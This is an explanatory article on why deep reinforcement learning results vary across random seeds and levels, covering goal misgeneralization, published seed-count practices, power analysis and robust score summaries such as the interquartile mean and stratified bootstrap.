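# Run-to-run variance and unstable generalization in deep reinforcement learning agents

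## Training runs, random seeds and procedurally generated levels

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error. The results are unusually hard to repeat. Running the same training code with a different random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can produce a network with a very different score. Networks that earn the same score in training can also behave differently in situations that training did not contain. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained a standard algorithm 100 times to swing a simulated pendulum upright, changing only the seed, and about 30 percent of the runs failed.

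### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and what it acts on is called its environment. One example of an environment is a maze game in which the agent controls a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. The game is part of Procgen, a suite of 16 video games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020). At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses a move. In the variant described in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the agent earns a reward of 10 only for reaching the goal object, and the attempt ends when it reaches the goal or after 500 steps.

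One such attempt is an episode. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, here either 10 or 0, and researchers usually average it over many episodes. The policy is the trained network's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Formally it assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

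where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.999, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 61 percent of an immediate one.

A run is the training of one agent from start to finish. The default run on one Procgen game lasts 200 million steps and takes roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), which partly explains why researchers have often trained only a handful of agents per experiment.

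Four algorithms recur in the literature on random seeds. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three of them on simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*.

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the future reward that would follow each available action, and then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, towards actions that turned out better than expected, under a hard limit on how far one update may move it.
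- PPO (proximal policy optimization) works in the same way but replaces the hard limit with a penalty or a clipped objective.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits actions that are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, and trains one network to estimate the value of an action and another to output the single action with the highest estimated value.

### What a training seed changes

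A computer generates random numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Training uses these numbers at several points, which Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) traced for DQN in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network starts from random weights. To explore, DQN takes only random actions at first, then reduces their share to 10 percent over the first million frames. It also stores past experience, typically the last million steps, and learns from small random batches of it. The environment may add more randomness. In some studies the training seed also determines the levels on which the agent trains.

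A run repeats exactly if all of these choices stay fixed. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training toolkit for the Gazebo robot simulator, tests this on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed ended with identical networks and a return of 18.43 each. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

Nagarajan and colleagues let one source of randomness vary at a time. For each condition, they trained five DQN agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, then scored each agent over 100 episodes.

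| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Rounding in GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Batches of stored data | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |

The ranking is uncertain because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Among the final networks, the spread from initial weights was significantly larger than the spread from GPU rounding only at the lenient 0.1 level. The batch condition appears to have the smallest spread here, but it had the largest standard deviation when the researchers compared each run's best network instead of its final one, because one run did exceptionally well. Score levels in the last row are not comparable with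 the others, because those agents trained on a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose.

The five agents in the GPU row shared the same initial weights, exploratory moves and batch draws, and differed only in tiny rounding errors. These errors did not change any choice of action for tens of thousands of steps, but by the end the scores had spread by 12 percent of their mean.

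Small early differences between runs can grow through a feedback loop, because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers. Suppose one mouse, wandering at random, finds the cheese twice in the first hundred episodes, and another never does. The first update makes the successful moves more likely, so the first mouse reaches the cheese more often and gathers more to learn from, while the second mouse's data contain no reward. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect, and in every condition with some randomness left in, they saw the spread between runs grow as training went on.

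Tanaka and Mahmood's figures fit this account. In their supervised-learning experiments, the scores of the middle 90 percent of runs never spanned more than 5 percent of the score range. For PPO on 21 simulated control tasks, they spanned 29 percent on average. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because the two kinds of training differ in many other ways.

### Levels and level seeds

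Many of the experiments on seeds use procedural generation, in which a program builds game content from random numbers instead of loading a fixed design. Each instance, such as one maze, is called a level. In Procgen, the generator decides the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. An agent that starts each episode on a newly generated level faces what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a sequence of related problems from a common distribution, and it has to learn a policy that works across them. Theorists write this as a family of decision problems indexed by a context $c$. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context is the seed, identifier or list of parameters that determines the level.

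The generator builds each level from a number called the level seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end. CoinRun's generator accepts about four billion level seeds, so the researchers could train on one set of levels and test on unseen levels from the same generator. The generalization gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen levels.

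Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, each for 256 million steps. Agents overfitted heavily below 4,000 levels and still noticeably at 16,000. On Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The standard test trains them on only 500 so that the gap stays visible. The Procgen researchers also tried training on levels in one fixed order, as in an ordinary video game. The agents became competent at the opening levels, but almost nothing they learned carried over when the order was random. A small gap does not always mean that an agent generalizes well, because in some of the games the agent does badly on both training and test levels.

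Researchers often write "seed" for both the training seed and the level seed. In the CoinRun paper, each level is generated from a seed, but the error bars show the spread "across 5 seeds", meaning five runs. For one set of curves in that paper, the researchers drew new training levels for every run; for another, all runs shared the same 500 levels. Only in the first design could two agents differ because one got a more useful set of levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's training seed sets both the initial weights and the training levels, so a difference between two of their agents could come from either.

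### Where the spread in a score comes from

Suppose a researcher trains one agent and reports an average return of 8 on unseen mazes. A different training seed might have produced a better or worse agent, and this spread across seeds is run-to-run variance. A different sample of test mazes might have been easier, since levels vary widely in difficulty in both CoinRun and Procgen. The same agent might also score differently if tested again on the same mazes, which is evaluation noise.

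Evaluation noise requires some randomness at test time. A policy that always takes its top-rated action plays the same episode every time in a deterministic game, so Nagarajan and colleagues had to give their Breakout agents 100 different starting positions. Procgen games are deterministic once the level is fixed, and even the enemies' apparently random decisions follow from the level seed. On a fixed level, the noise comes from the policy, if it samples its actions at random.

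*Let's Play Again* (2019), by Clary, Foley and colleagues, shows how large the noise can be on Atari games. The researchers trained ten agents with different seeds for each pairing of three algorithms and five games, then had each agent play 100 times. In one pairing, all ten agents had similar score distributions, so a researcher who sampled only a few scores from each would have mistaken evaluation noise for a difference between seeds. On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when pooled across agents, which suggests that the training runs differed. On Q*bert, under one algorithm, individual agents produced two clusters, and the overall mean of about 2,425 was among the scores they achieved least often.

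Running more test episodes reduces evaluation noise, and using more test levels reduces the variation caused by which levels are sampled. Both take little compute compared with training. But neither reduces the uncertainty that comes from having trained only one agent, which can be shown precisely with a formula for the variance of an average score.

### Underspecification and goal misgeneralization

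Agents that have learned different goals can earn the same score. If the cheese sits in the upper right corner of every training maze, an agent that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the upper right corner make the same moves and earn the same return. Their returns also match on unseen levels from that generator, so the generalization gap does not show which goal an agent learned. Telling them apart requires a distinguishing level, where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, such as a maze with the cheese in the lower left.

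In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the cheese to random places after training. The agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

Underspecification makes such a result possible because many different learned solutions fit the training task equally well, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to machine learning, in a study of supervised learning in areas such as medical imaging and language processing. The paper contrasts underspecification with a structural conflict, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. Identically trained models should all fail in the same way under a structural conflict, whereas under underspecification, models with equal test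 scores can diverge when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues found that a new random seed was enough to cause this divergence.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of skill. When they instead gave it a partner that chose the wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization, moving around obstacles as well as before while following its partner from one penalty to the next.

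Langosco and colleagues formalize goal misgeneralization by comparing two models of the agent's path, one of something that maximizes some reward and one of an arbitrary fixed policy. The goal has misgeneralized if the reward model explains the path better but the actual return is low. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could perform the task after brief further tuning. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

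Training runs with different seeds can agree even when the task is underspecified. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several training seeds. According to Shah and colleagues, the solution a network learns depends partly on its inductive biases, the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour, and partly on chance, such as the initial weights. If the bias is strong, every run may learn to go to the corner. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned the intended goal. Disagreement between runs with equal training scores is much stronger evidence that training did not determine which goal the agent would learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found such disagreement in mazes that set colour against shape.

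### Three views of why seeds matter

Researchers who accept all of this can still disagree about its importance. They disagree about what to expect on unseen levels, whether more or better-chosen training levels would help, what the findings mean for language models trained by reinforcement learning, and how much anyone can conclude about an agent from a single run.

On the reporting view, for which Henderson and colleagues supplied much of the early evidence, differences between seeds mainly make comparisons between algorithms unreliable, and the solution is more runs and better statistics. On the repair view, large differences are a fault in training that better methods can remove. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Tanaka and Mahmood found that normalizing signals inside the network narrowed the spread for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC, another common algorithm. On the underspecification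 view, differences in behaviour between equally successful runs show that the reward and the training levels did not fully specify what the agent should learn. In that case, an agent can train smoothly and score well but still have learned the wrong thing.

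## The case that published comparisons rested on too few seeds

Reinforcement learning researchers measure progress by training a new algorithm a few times on a standard task, doing the same with an established algorithm, and publishing the two average returns. If those averages vary widely with the random seed, some published improvements come only from lucky seeds, and other researchers waste effort trying to reproduce or build on them.

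Tanaka and Mahmood found a 30 percent failure rate on the pendulum task. At that rate, a lab that trains five PPO agents has a 17 percent chance of seeing no failures and a 16 percent chance of seeing three or more. Failed runs score near zero, so a lab with no failures will get an average return at least two and a half times as high as a lab with three or more, even though both ran the same code.

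### Ten runs of one algorithm

The best-known evidence comes from Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They tested whether a researcher could make a baseline look significantly worse, or a new method significantly better, just by varying the seed. They tuned TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a flat two-legged robot learns to run, then trained it ten times with the best settings, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves differed so clearly that a reader would have taken them for different algorithms.

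A t-test on the two groups, which came from the same distribution, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The t statistic is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard error of that difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution.

Henderson and colleagues published the same comparison later that year, with the same t and p to four decimal places. The two papers share lead authors, so this looks like one split reported twice rather than a replication.

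Ten runs of identical code can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If a test's false-positive rate matches the usual 0.05 threshold, about six of those splits will on average appear significant by chance, so finding one is unsurprising.

The reported p-value of 0.0016 is hard to take at face value because a t-test on so few runs assumes that scores follow a bell curve. One way to test a split without that assumption is to count how many of the 126 possible splits separate the groups at least as widely, but the smallest p-value this method can give is 1/126, or about 0.008. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 control tasks, and only about 32 percent of the resulting score distributions passed a test for a bell curve. Many were lopsided or had two peaks.

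The two reported numbers also cannot come from a single test on ten scores, because t = −9.09 would then give a p-value of about 0.00002. Islam and colleagues explain in a footnote that they averaged the test over all of training. Successive points on a learning curve come from the same ten agents, so averaging over them adds little independent evidence. In the same footnote, they report no significant difference for Hopper, a one-legged robot (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

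The experiment shows that two five-run averages of unchanged code can differ enough to look like results from two different algorithms. That is a good reason to distrust a published comparison based on five runs and no statistical test, but the experiment does not measure how often such differences occur.

Judging whether a significance test is reliable with only a few runs requires its false-positive rate, the share of comparisons between identical algorithms that it wrongly declares different. A researcher could train one algorithm 100 times, draw two separate groups of five runs at random, apply the test, and repeat the draw thousands of times. With a 0.05 threshold, about 5 percent of the draws should come out significant, and a much higher share would mean that the test is unreliable with so few runs. Training the algorithm only ten times would not be enough, because the groups would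 overlap heavily from one draw to the next. The experiment would also need to cover many tasks, since results already differed between HalfCheetah and Hopper. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) examines the related question of how the number of seeds affects the probability of each kind of statistical error.

High variance between runs does not cause false discoveries if researchers use a sound significance test, because the test accounts for that variance. With five noisy runs, such a test will usually fail to detect any difference. In 2017, however, few reinforcement learning papers tested for significance, as Henderson and colleagues noted, so readers had to judge from the averages alone.

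Henderson and colleagues trained four algorithms on four simulated robot tasks, but some later summaries make the evidence sound broader. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, reports five algorithms on six tasks and includes TD3 and SAC, which Henderson and colleagues did not use.

### How uncertain the averages were

Henderson and colleagues also calculated how precisely five runs estimate an algorithm's average return. They used the bootstrap, which treats the five results as if they were all possible runs. It draws five results from them at random, allowing repeats, averages them, and does this 10,000 times. The spread of those averages gives a 95 percent confidence interval. They tested TRPO, PPO and DDPG, as well as ACKTR, a relative of TRPO that limits the size of each update using an approximation that takes less computation.

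| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: mean return (95% interval) | Hopper: mean return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| TRPO | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

For DDPG on Hopper, the confidence interval is wider than the mean. For TRPO on the same task, it spans only about 7 percent of the mean, so five runs may be plenty for one algorithm and far too few for another. On HalfCheetah, DDPG's average is 30 percent higher than ACKTR's, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.10). A paper that reported only the averages could have presented that difference as a clear advance.

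The ranking also depends on the task. DDPG comes first on HalfCheetah and last on Hopper, and Henderson and colleagues warned that showing results only from the favourable task would be unfair.

These intervals may be too narrow, because the bootstrap cannot account for kinds of run missing from the sample. In *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval from 20 runs was wider than the interval from 3 on two tasks, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not.

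### The practices behind the numbers

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven papers that had introduced or benchmarked popular algorithms. Three of the papers used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. Even five runs on each of 50 Atari games, at the standard 200 million frames, take more than 1,000 GPU days in total, according to Google's *RLiable* (2021). Islam, Henderson and their colleagues also used five runs for most of their own experiments, although Islam and colleagues advised others to use more.

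In the remaining two papers, the researchers averaged only their best runs. Mnih and colleagues (2016) used the top five, and Wu and colleagues (2017), who introduced ACKTR, used the top two or three. If scores follow a bell curve, the best two of five runs will on average score 0.83 standard deviations above the algorithm's true mean, and the best three will score 0.55 above it. An algorithm scored this way can appear better than an equally good baseline whose average includes every run.

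*RLDISCOVER* (2026) measures this selection effect. Its language model writes variants of reinforcement learning algorithms, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. When the researchers trained and scored the winners again, the scores fell on seven of nine tasks and rose on two. Most of the drops were modest, at 0.071 or less on the project's own fitness scale. Chance in a small sample had a larger effect on MountainCar, where a run either succeeds, with a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. One winning program averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, but −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded.

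Researchers could also search for a good seed directly. Islam and colleagues found code for this in several public codebases, including rllab, which they used for their own TRPO experiments, though this does not show how many published results relied on such code. Choosing the best of many seeds is reasonable for an engineer who needs one working robot controller, but it misrepresents the algorithm unless the paper counts the discarded runs as part of the method. Henderson and colleagues similarly made an exception for algorithms that explicitly include seed selection.

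Researchers could also raise a score by reporting the best point in training instead of the average. After 500 iterations on Hopper, the TRPO agents trained by Islam and colleagues had an average return of 2,021 and a maximum average return of 3,229. Many papers gave only the maximum. An agent could also earn a high return while behaving poorly. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so Henderson and colleagues recommended publishing videos along with scores.

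Two papers could name the same algorithm but use code that behaved quite differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah with the same network size. The average returns were 4,198 for OpenAI's Baselines, 2,771 for rllab++ and 1,573 for rllab. The gap between the highest and lowest is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance differences between seeds would not easily explain it. The gap between Baselines and rllab++ is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be partly or entirely due to chance.

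Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, had even larger effects. On HalfCheetah, PPO earned an average of 2,201 with a policy network of two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units and everything else unchanged. Papers often did not say which values researchers had tried, so readers could not tell whether a new algorithm was better than the baseline or had only been tuned more carefully. Islam and colleagues found that TRPO and DDPG both did best on HalfCheetah with the larger 400 and 300 network, and that two earlier papers had weakened their baselines by using smaller networks.

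More seeds would not have corrected for badly tuned baselines, because fifty runs of such a baseline only give a very precise estimate of its performance. Henderson and colleagues therefore considered full reporting of hyperparameters, code and evaluation methods the most important step, ahead of any particular number of runs.

### Which practices persist

Researchers now commonly report several runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a survey of work on controlling physical systems such as fluid flows, describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice.

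The habit of reporting variance across runs has spread unevenly. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. It included only papers that were highly cited or from highly ranked venues, and two reviewers assessed each one. Of these papers, 38 (58 percent) did not discuss multiple runs or the variance between them, only 22 (33 percent) analysed variance over several runs, and 21 (32 percent) gave no hyperparameters. These figures describe one applied field and probably overstate the problem in research on the algorithms themselves, but every paper appeared after the 2017 warnings.

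Differences between codebases have also persisted. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five popular versions of PPO on 56 Atari games in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, with five runs per game and matching hyperparameters. Three versions beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15 percent. Even the three stronger versions differed significantly in nine games. In three of those games, the cause was a limit on episode length, and the differences disappeared when all versions used the same limit. The team also found 23 papers that had treated different versions of an algorithm as equivalent, but because they searched by keyword, this number does not show how common the mistake is.

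Hundal and colleagues then repeated three of Islam and colleagues' DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah with a different codebase, Stable Baselines3. Larger training batches still gave the best results, but the network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units no longer beat every smaller one. Islam and colleagues had also found that leaving rewards unscaled worked much better than scaling them down, but Hundal and colleagues saw no clear difference.

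Hundal and colleagues attribute the two changed results to the codebase, which is plausible given the PPO results. But both teams trained only five agents per setting, and Henderson and colleagues' five-run interval for the same algorithm and task ran from 3,664 to 6,574. The seeds could account for some of the disagreement, and five runs per setting are too few to separate the two explanations.

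## How many runs to train and how to report them

Researchers who see the problem with seeds as a reporting failure propose training each algorithm more times and publishing the average with its uncertainty. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a breed of laboratory rat and each trained agent to one animal. One rat's performance in a maze is weak evidence about the breed, so a researcher averages over many rats. The number needed depends on how much the rats vary and how small a difference between breeds the researcher wants to detect.

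### Calculating the number of runs

Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis. Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms N times each, and each algorithm's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s. The average of N runs has a variance of s²/N. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s²/N, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is s√(2/N).

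With the usual 0.05 threshold, a test declares the difference significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Call this number z_a. Now suppose one algorithm really is better by an amount d. If d were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would miss the threshold in half of all experiments, because it scatters evenly around d. To reach significance in 80 percent of experiments, d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, since 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Call the 0.84 z_b. The 80 percent is the test's power. So d must equal (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/N), which rearranges to

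$$N = \frac{2 s^2 (z_a + z_b)^2}{d^2}$$

If the standard deviation s is 200 points and the true difference is also 200, N is 15.7, or 16 runs of each algorithm. If the true difference is 100, N is 62.8, or 63 runs of each. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With five runs of each algorithm, a researcher has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.8 standard deviations or more, which here means 354 points. The formula treats s as known, so a researcher who has to estimate s from the same runs needs about one more run of each algorithm.

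Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test, which allows the two spreads to differ, gave p = 0.1. The team calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51 percent of the time with five runs of each variant and 19 percent with ten. They then trained ten of each and got p = 0.0037.

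Their calculation tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. The two-sided formula above, with the sum of their two variances in place of 2s², gives 12 runs. Both calculations assume the pilot's difference is the true one, which is risky because five runs give a poor estimate of it. A safer choice for d is the smallest difference that would matter to the researcher.

### Tests for small samples

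In the same pilot, a bootstrap interval for the difference between the two variants excluded zero, but Welch's test found no significant difference. To measure each test's false-positive rate, Colas and colleagues repeatedly compared two random groups drawn from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With five runs per group, the rate was about 10 percent for the bootstrap and slightly more than 5 percent for Welch's test. These rates are rough because every group was drawn from the same 42 runs, and they cover only one algorithm on one task.

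The bootstrap does badly with five runs because so few runs poorly represent all the runs that could have happened. Welch's test makes up for small samples by requiring a larger difference. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend Welch's test with a significance threshold below 0.05, and advise against the bootstrap below 20 runs. Even so, when they compared five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same code, the difference was significant under both tests (p = 0.031 for Welch's). Henderson and colleagues reported a similar result from splitting ten TRPO runs.

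Small pilots can also mislead the power analysis by underestimating the standard deviation. If the true value is 1, about one five-run pilot in six will estimate it at 0.6 or lower. Colas and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 0.9 takes 17 runs of each algorithm, but a researcher who relied on the estimate of 0.6 would plan only 7. Colas and colleagues suggest at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most researchers train for the final experiment.

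### Why more test episodes cannot replace more runs

Testing is much cheaper than training, so it is tempting to train one agent and test it for longer. Suppose N runs each play L test levels, with E episodes per level. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run×level}}}{NL} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{NLE}$$

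The run variance measures how much the agents differ in their average ability. The level variance measures how much harder some levels are for every agent. The third term captures the interaction between agent and level. For example, one agent may do better on a particular level than its overall ability would suggest, while another does worse. Extra episodes reduce only the last term, evaluation noise.

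Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, estimated all four variances on a small task in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid-world simulator. The agent sees only the cells in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two networks 30 times each: an LSTM, which can carry information from one step to the next, and a smaller network without memory. Every trained agent played the same 64 test levels four times.

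With each episode scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimates for the network without memory were 0.0032 for runs, 0.0911 for levels, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for evaluation. Putting these into the formula gives the standard errors below, in percentage points of success. The fourth column applies to claims about those particular levels, where the level term drops out, and the fifth to claims about new levels from the same generator.

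| Runs | Test levels | Episodes per level | Standard error, these levels | Standard error, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 64 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 64 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 640 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Evaluation noise is by far the largest of the four variances, about 40 times the run variance, but averaging over 64 test levels divides it by 64. One agent playing each level 100 times takes 6,400 episodes and gives a standard error of 5.9 points, while ten agents playing each level once take only 640 episodes and give a standard error of 2.4 points. For claims about new levels, the standard error is still 3.8 points with 100 runs, because the 64 levels are only a sample. Ten runs tested on 640 levels give a smaller error.

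Reveron-Fonseca's LSTM succeeded in 84.0 percent of test episodes and the network without memory in 58.9 percent, a gap of 25.1 percentage points. At 80 percent power, detecting a true gap of 20 points would take 3 pairs of runs, 10 points would take 11 pairs, and 5 points would take 43. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once would reduce the 43 pairs only to 36.

Extra testing does help with some measures. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate during training passed a set threshold twice in a row. Replaying the saved networks changed this result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and evaluation noise made up 76 percent of its variance. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 pairs with one evaluation each, but 46 with three. These estimates come from one task, one algorithm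 and very small networks, and the proportions could be quite different on another task. A short pilot with repeated tests would show a researcher whether extra testing helps.

### One hundred runs on each Atari game

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier results on the benchmark came from three or five runs. Including some extra runs and a variant of one algorithm, the study used 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time, which few labs could afford.

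To simulate many small studies, the team repeatedly drew a few of its 100 runs at random, calculated the statistic that a paper would have published, and checked how much it changed from draw to draw. To get the usual statistic on this benchmark, researchers rescaled each game's score so that random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1, averaged the runs on each game, and took the median of the 26 averages.

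These medians varied enough to reverse a ranking. The published figures put the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger study suggests DER may be better.

The median score across games is also biased when it is computed from a few runs, meaning it is wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose an algorithm always scores 1.0 on one game and 0.4 on another, and scores 0 or 1 with equal chance on a third. Its true averages are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With a single run per game, the median is 0.4 half of the time and 1.0 the other half, which averages 0.7. With more runs, the third game's average gets closer to 0.5 and the bias shrinks. For SPR, one of the Atari algorithms, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, about a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

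Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed 50 to 100 runs before its 95 percent confidence interval became acceptably narrow, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers had assumed were enough. They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25 percent improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10 percent one.

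Reporting maximum scores distorted comparisons even more. The paper on CURL, one of the five algorithms, reported each agent's best result from ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published figure, although the CURL paper had presented CURL as the better algorithm. If ten test results were independent and equally good on average, the highest would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Much of the apparent lead of another method, SUNRISE, over DER came from taking the best of eight hyperparameter settings separately for each game.

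Agarwal and colleagues point out that when selection is part of the method, as when an engineer trains ten agents and keeps the best, the best of the ten runs counts as a single result. Measuring how well that procedure works would take several batches of ten runs.

Fixing the seeds does not solve the problem either. The team trained DER 100 times and then again with the same 100 seeds, and the two sets of scores had little correlation, because GPU arithmetic does not repeat exactly. This also makes it less useful to compare two algorithms seed by seed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the scores of two algorithms as unpaired. Reveron-Fonseca paired them on a processor where runs repeat exactly, but the score differences varied about as much as they would have without pairing.

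### Summarizing scores from many games

Since few labs can train 50 runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues recommend tools that extract more information from a handful of runs. An invented example with three games and four runs per game shows how they work. The scores use the same scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human.

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
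| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Ten of the twelve runs scored below 1, but a single score of 6.2 raises the mean to 1.0, which suggests human-level play. The median of the three game averages is 0.7, which is just the average for game B.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest three of the twelve scores (0.0, 0.2 and 0.3) and the highest three (0.9, 1.1 and 6.2), then averages the middle six (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8) to get 0.55. If the 6.2 had been 0.8, the mean would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.55, but the interquartile mean would not have changed. The interquartile mean also varies less from sample to sample than the median because it uses half of the data. On Atari 100k, its intervals were much narrower than the median's, and its bias for SPR with three runs was about 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the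 median.

The stratified bootstrap gives a 95 percent confidence interval for this number. The researcher draws four scores at random from game A's four, allowing repeats, then does the same for B and C. One draw might give 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 for A, 0.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.1 for B, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for C, with an interquartile mean of 0.53. The researcher repeats this many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000), sorts the resulting means, and drops the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The interval is the range of those that remain. Drawing separately within each game, or stratum, keeps every game equally represented.

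The interval describes how the result might change with new runs on the same games. It does not cover how the algorithm would do on other games, and resampling the games as well made the intervals much wider.

A performance profile shows the whole spread of scores across runs instead of one number. For each score threshold, it gives the share of runs that score above that threshold.

| Threshold | Runs above it | Share |
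|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 of 12 | 8% |

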